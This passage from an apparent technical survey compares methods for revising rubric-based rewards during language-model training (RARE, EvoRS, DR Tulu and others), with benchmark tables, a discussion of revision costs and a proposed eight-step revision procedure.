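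(typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where the gradient describes how the probability of a response changes with the model's parameters. Suppose the lift rubric lacks a criterion for accuracy with a weight of 5 and one for escape from a fire with a weight of 3. The second factor is 8, and adding the accuracy criterion reduces it to 3.

The argument assumes that every added criterion is part of true quality and has the right weight. If the model adds "uses headings" with a weight of 2, and headings don't matter, the same reasoning gives a factor of 10. The proof therefore supports adding correct criteria, but it doesn't show that a model will find them.

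Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The held-out score in the table uses only human-written criteria, so the policy gets no credit there for meeting the new ones.

| Reward | Held-out score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
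| With RLCF's universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs, starting model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The policy with the best AlpacaEval result scored 8.6 points above the one trained with the human-written rubric, but its lead falls to 2.4 points after adjusting for length. Comparing pairs of responses did about as well as reading single responses on the held-out score, but its advantage is clearer on Arena-Hard. A separate policy trained on science and mathematics prompts scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, compared with 36.2% with human-written rubrics. That gain is small, but it comes from a test with known answers.

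### What different systems revise

Later systems differ in how much of the reward they let change.

| System | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Temporary criteria added to a fixed rubric |
| DR Tulu | A changing pool of criteria added to a fixed rubric |
| RARE | Criteria that every current response fully meets |
| MetaRubric | Criteria and their weights |
| RACE | The model that writes the rubrics |
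| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring methods and the rule for combining scores |

DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing research reports, always keeps its initial criteria. It favours those later criteria whose scores vary most between current responses. MetaRubric, described earlier, also changes the judging instructions so that the judge scores coverage and support separately. In RACE, the co-evolution set-up mentioned earlier, a model that is still being trained produces the standard.

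RARE makes narrower changes. If all eight current responses get full marks on a criterion, a model may replace it with one that separates them. It can replace up to three criteria at a time, but the number of criteria and their maximum scores stay the same. In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so the model replaced that criterion with one on whether the story explained its events. A script that left its supernatural events unexplained dropped from full marks to zero.

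Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that penalize an observed flaw. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.0 out of 100 with fixed rubrics, 74.0 with replacements that reward qualities and 75.8 with replacements that penalize flaws. This is some of the best evidence that absence criteria help in training, since the two kinds of replacement otherwise used the same procedure. On WritingBench, however, replacements that penalize flaws raised the score only from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

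Dropping a criterion that every response meets could let the policy get worse at meeting it later, but Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the old criteria.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that new criteria sometimes can't fix a faulty reward. A response with invented statistics may still score highly even with a criterion for evidence, because the judge balances that criterion against everything else. A separate penalty would lower the score more reliably. In EvoRS, a designer model examines recent responses and their scores every five training steps and proposes several changes to the reward. EvoRS tests each change on the same stored responses and keeps the current system if none is better. The table shows average scores from three judges for Qwen3-4B.

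| Reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS, changing criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In role-play, most of the gain disappeared when EvoRS could change only the criteria, or when training used its final reward from the start. The best reward may therefore depend on what the policy currently gets wrong. On writing tasks, all the trained policies scored within a point of each other, so a fixed rubric would have done nearly as well.

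DR Tulu's method did slightly worse than fixed per-prompt rubrics both here and in Tian and colleagues' experiments, where it scored 70.4. Both teams tested a competitor's method on tasks it wasn't designed for, so these results are weak evidence against DR Tulu itself. They do show that changing a rubric doesn't automatically improve it.

### What revision costs

Scores from before and after a revision aren't comparable. Suppose four letters are all courteous and average 0.8. The developers replace check D with "does not bury the dates under an apology", which two of the letters fail. The average drops to 0.75 although no letter has changed. A plot of the reward during training would show a decline, and a revision that made the rubric easier would make the model appear to improve.

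A model that writes criteria can also add its own preferences. In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks for an economical way to make a chemical, with its hazards. The human-written rubric has positive weights totalling 51. The model added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43, nearly half of the available credit. Some repeat human criteria, such as using the requested starting material. Others require purification steps and advice on larger-scale production, which the user didn't request, and another requires the response to be concise.

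Using the same model to revise the criteria and give the final scores can hide such preferences, and RARE used GPT-5.4 for both. Tian and colleagues had some protection against this, because Claude Sonnet 5 and the doctoral students also preferred the new scripts.

People also review less of what the policy learns from. Rezaei and colleagues' general training run made three passes through 1,500 prompts. At about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, it would have produced roughly 36,000 new criteria, compared with about 15,500 written by people. Reading the new ones at ten seconds each would take 100 hours, and many would have affected only one update.

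### A revision rule

A team could keep most of the benefits of revision, with fewer of these costs, by changing the rubric rarely and testing each change on stored responses:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of prompts. Use the first to look for faults. Never train on the second or use it to choose criteria.
2. At fixed intervals, such as every 50 steps, run the checks with other judges and have someone read a sample of responses.
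3. Revise only for a fault that someone can name and that appears in several responses. A reward that has stopped rising isn't enough.
4. Make the smallest change that addresses the fault, and have a person approve the wording and weight. Keep essential criteria even if every response meets them.
5. Score the same stored responses with the old and new rubrics. Accept the change only if the faulty responses fall below sound ones and known good responses keep their place.
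6. Continue training from one saved policy with each rubric and compare the results. Tian and colleagues did this for a rubric shared across prompts, and the revised version gave better final scores for all three types of video.
7. Number each version of the rubric and start a new reward plot with it.
8. Use the second group of prompts for the final comparison, with outside readers and a judge that had no part in training. If the team then revises the rubric because of the result, it needs a new group for the next final test.

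Suppose the readers in step 2 find several letters that promise a stair assistance team. The project team proposes criterion F from the previous section, which rules out details missing from the manager's notes, with a weight of 5. As before, this puts the honest draft above the letter with the invented service. Among the other stored letters, the good one with the real porter stays at 1.0, and the one with the wrong date falls to 0.67. The letter with 40 extra words of apology still scores 1.0, so the project team can accept F but needs a separate change to penalize padding.
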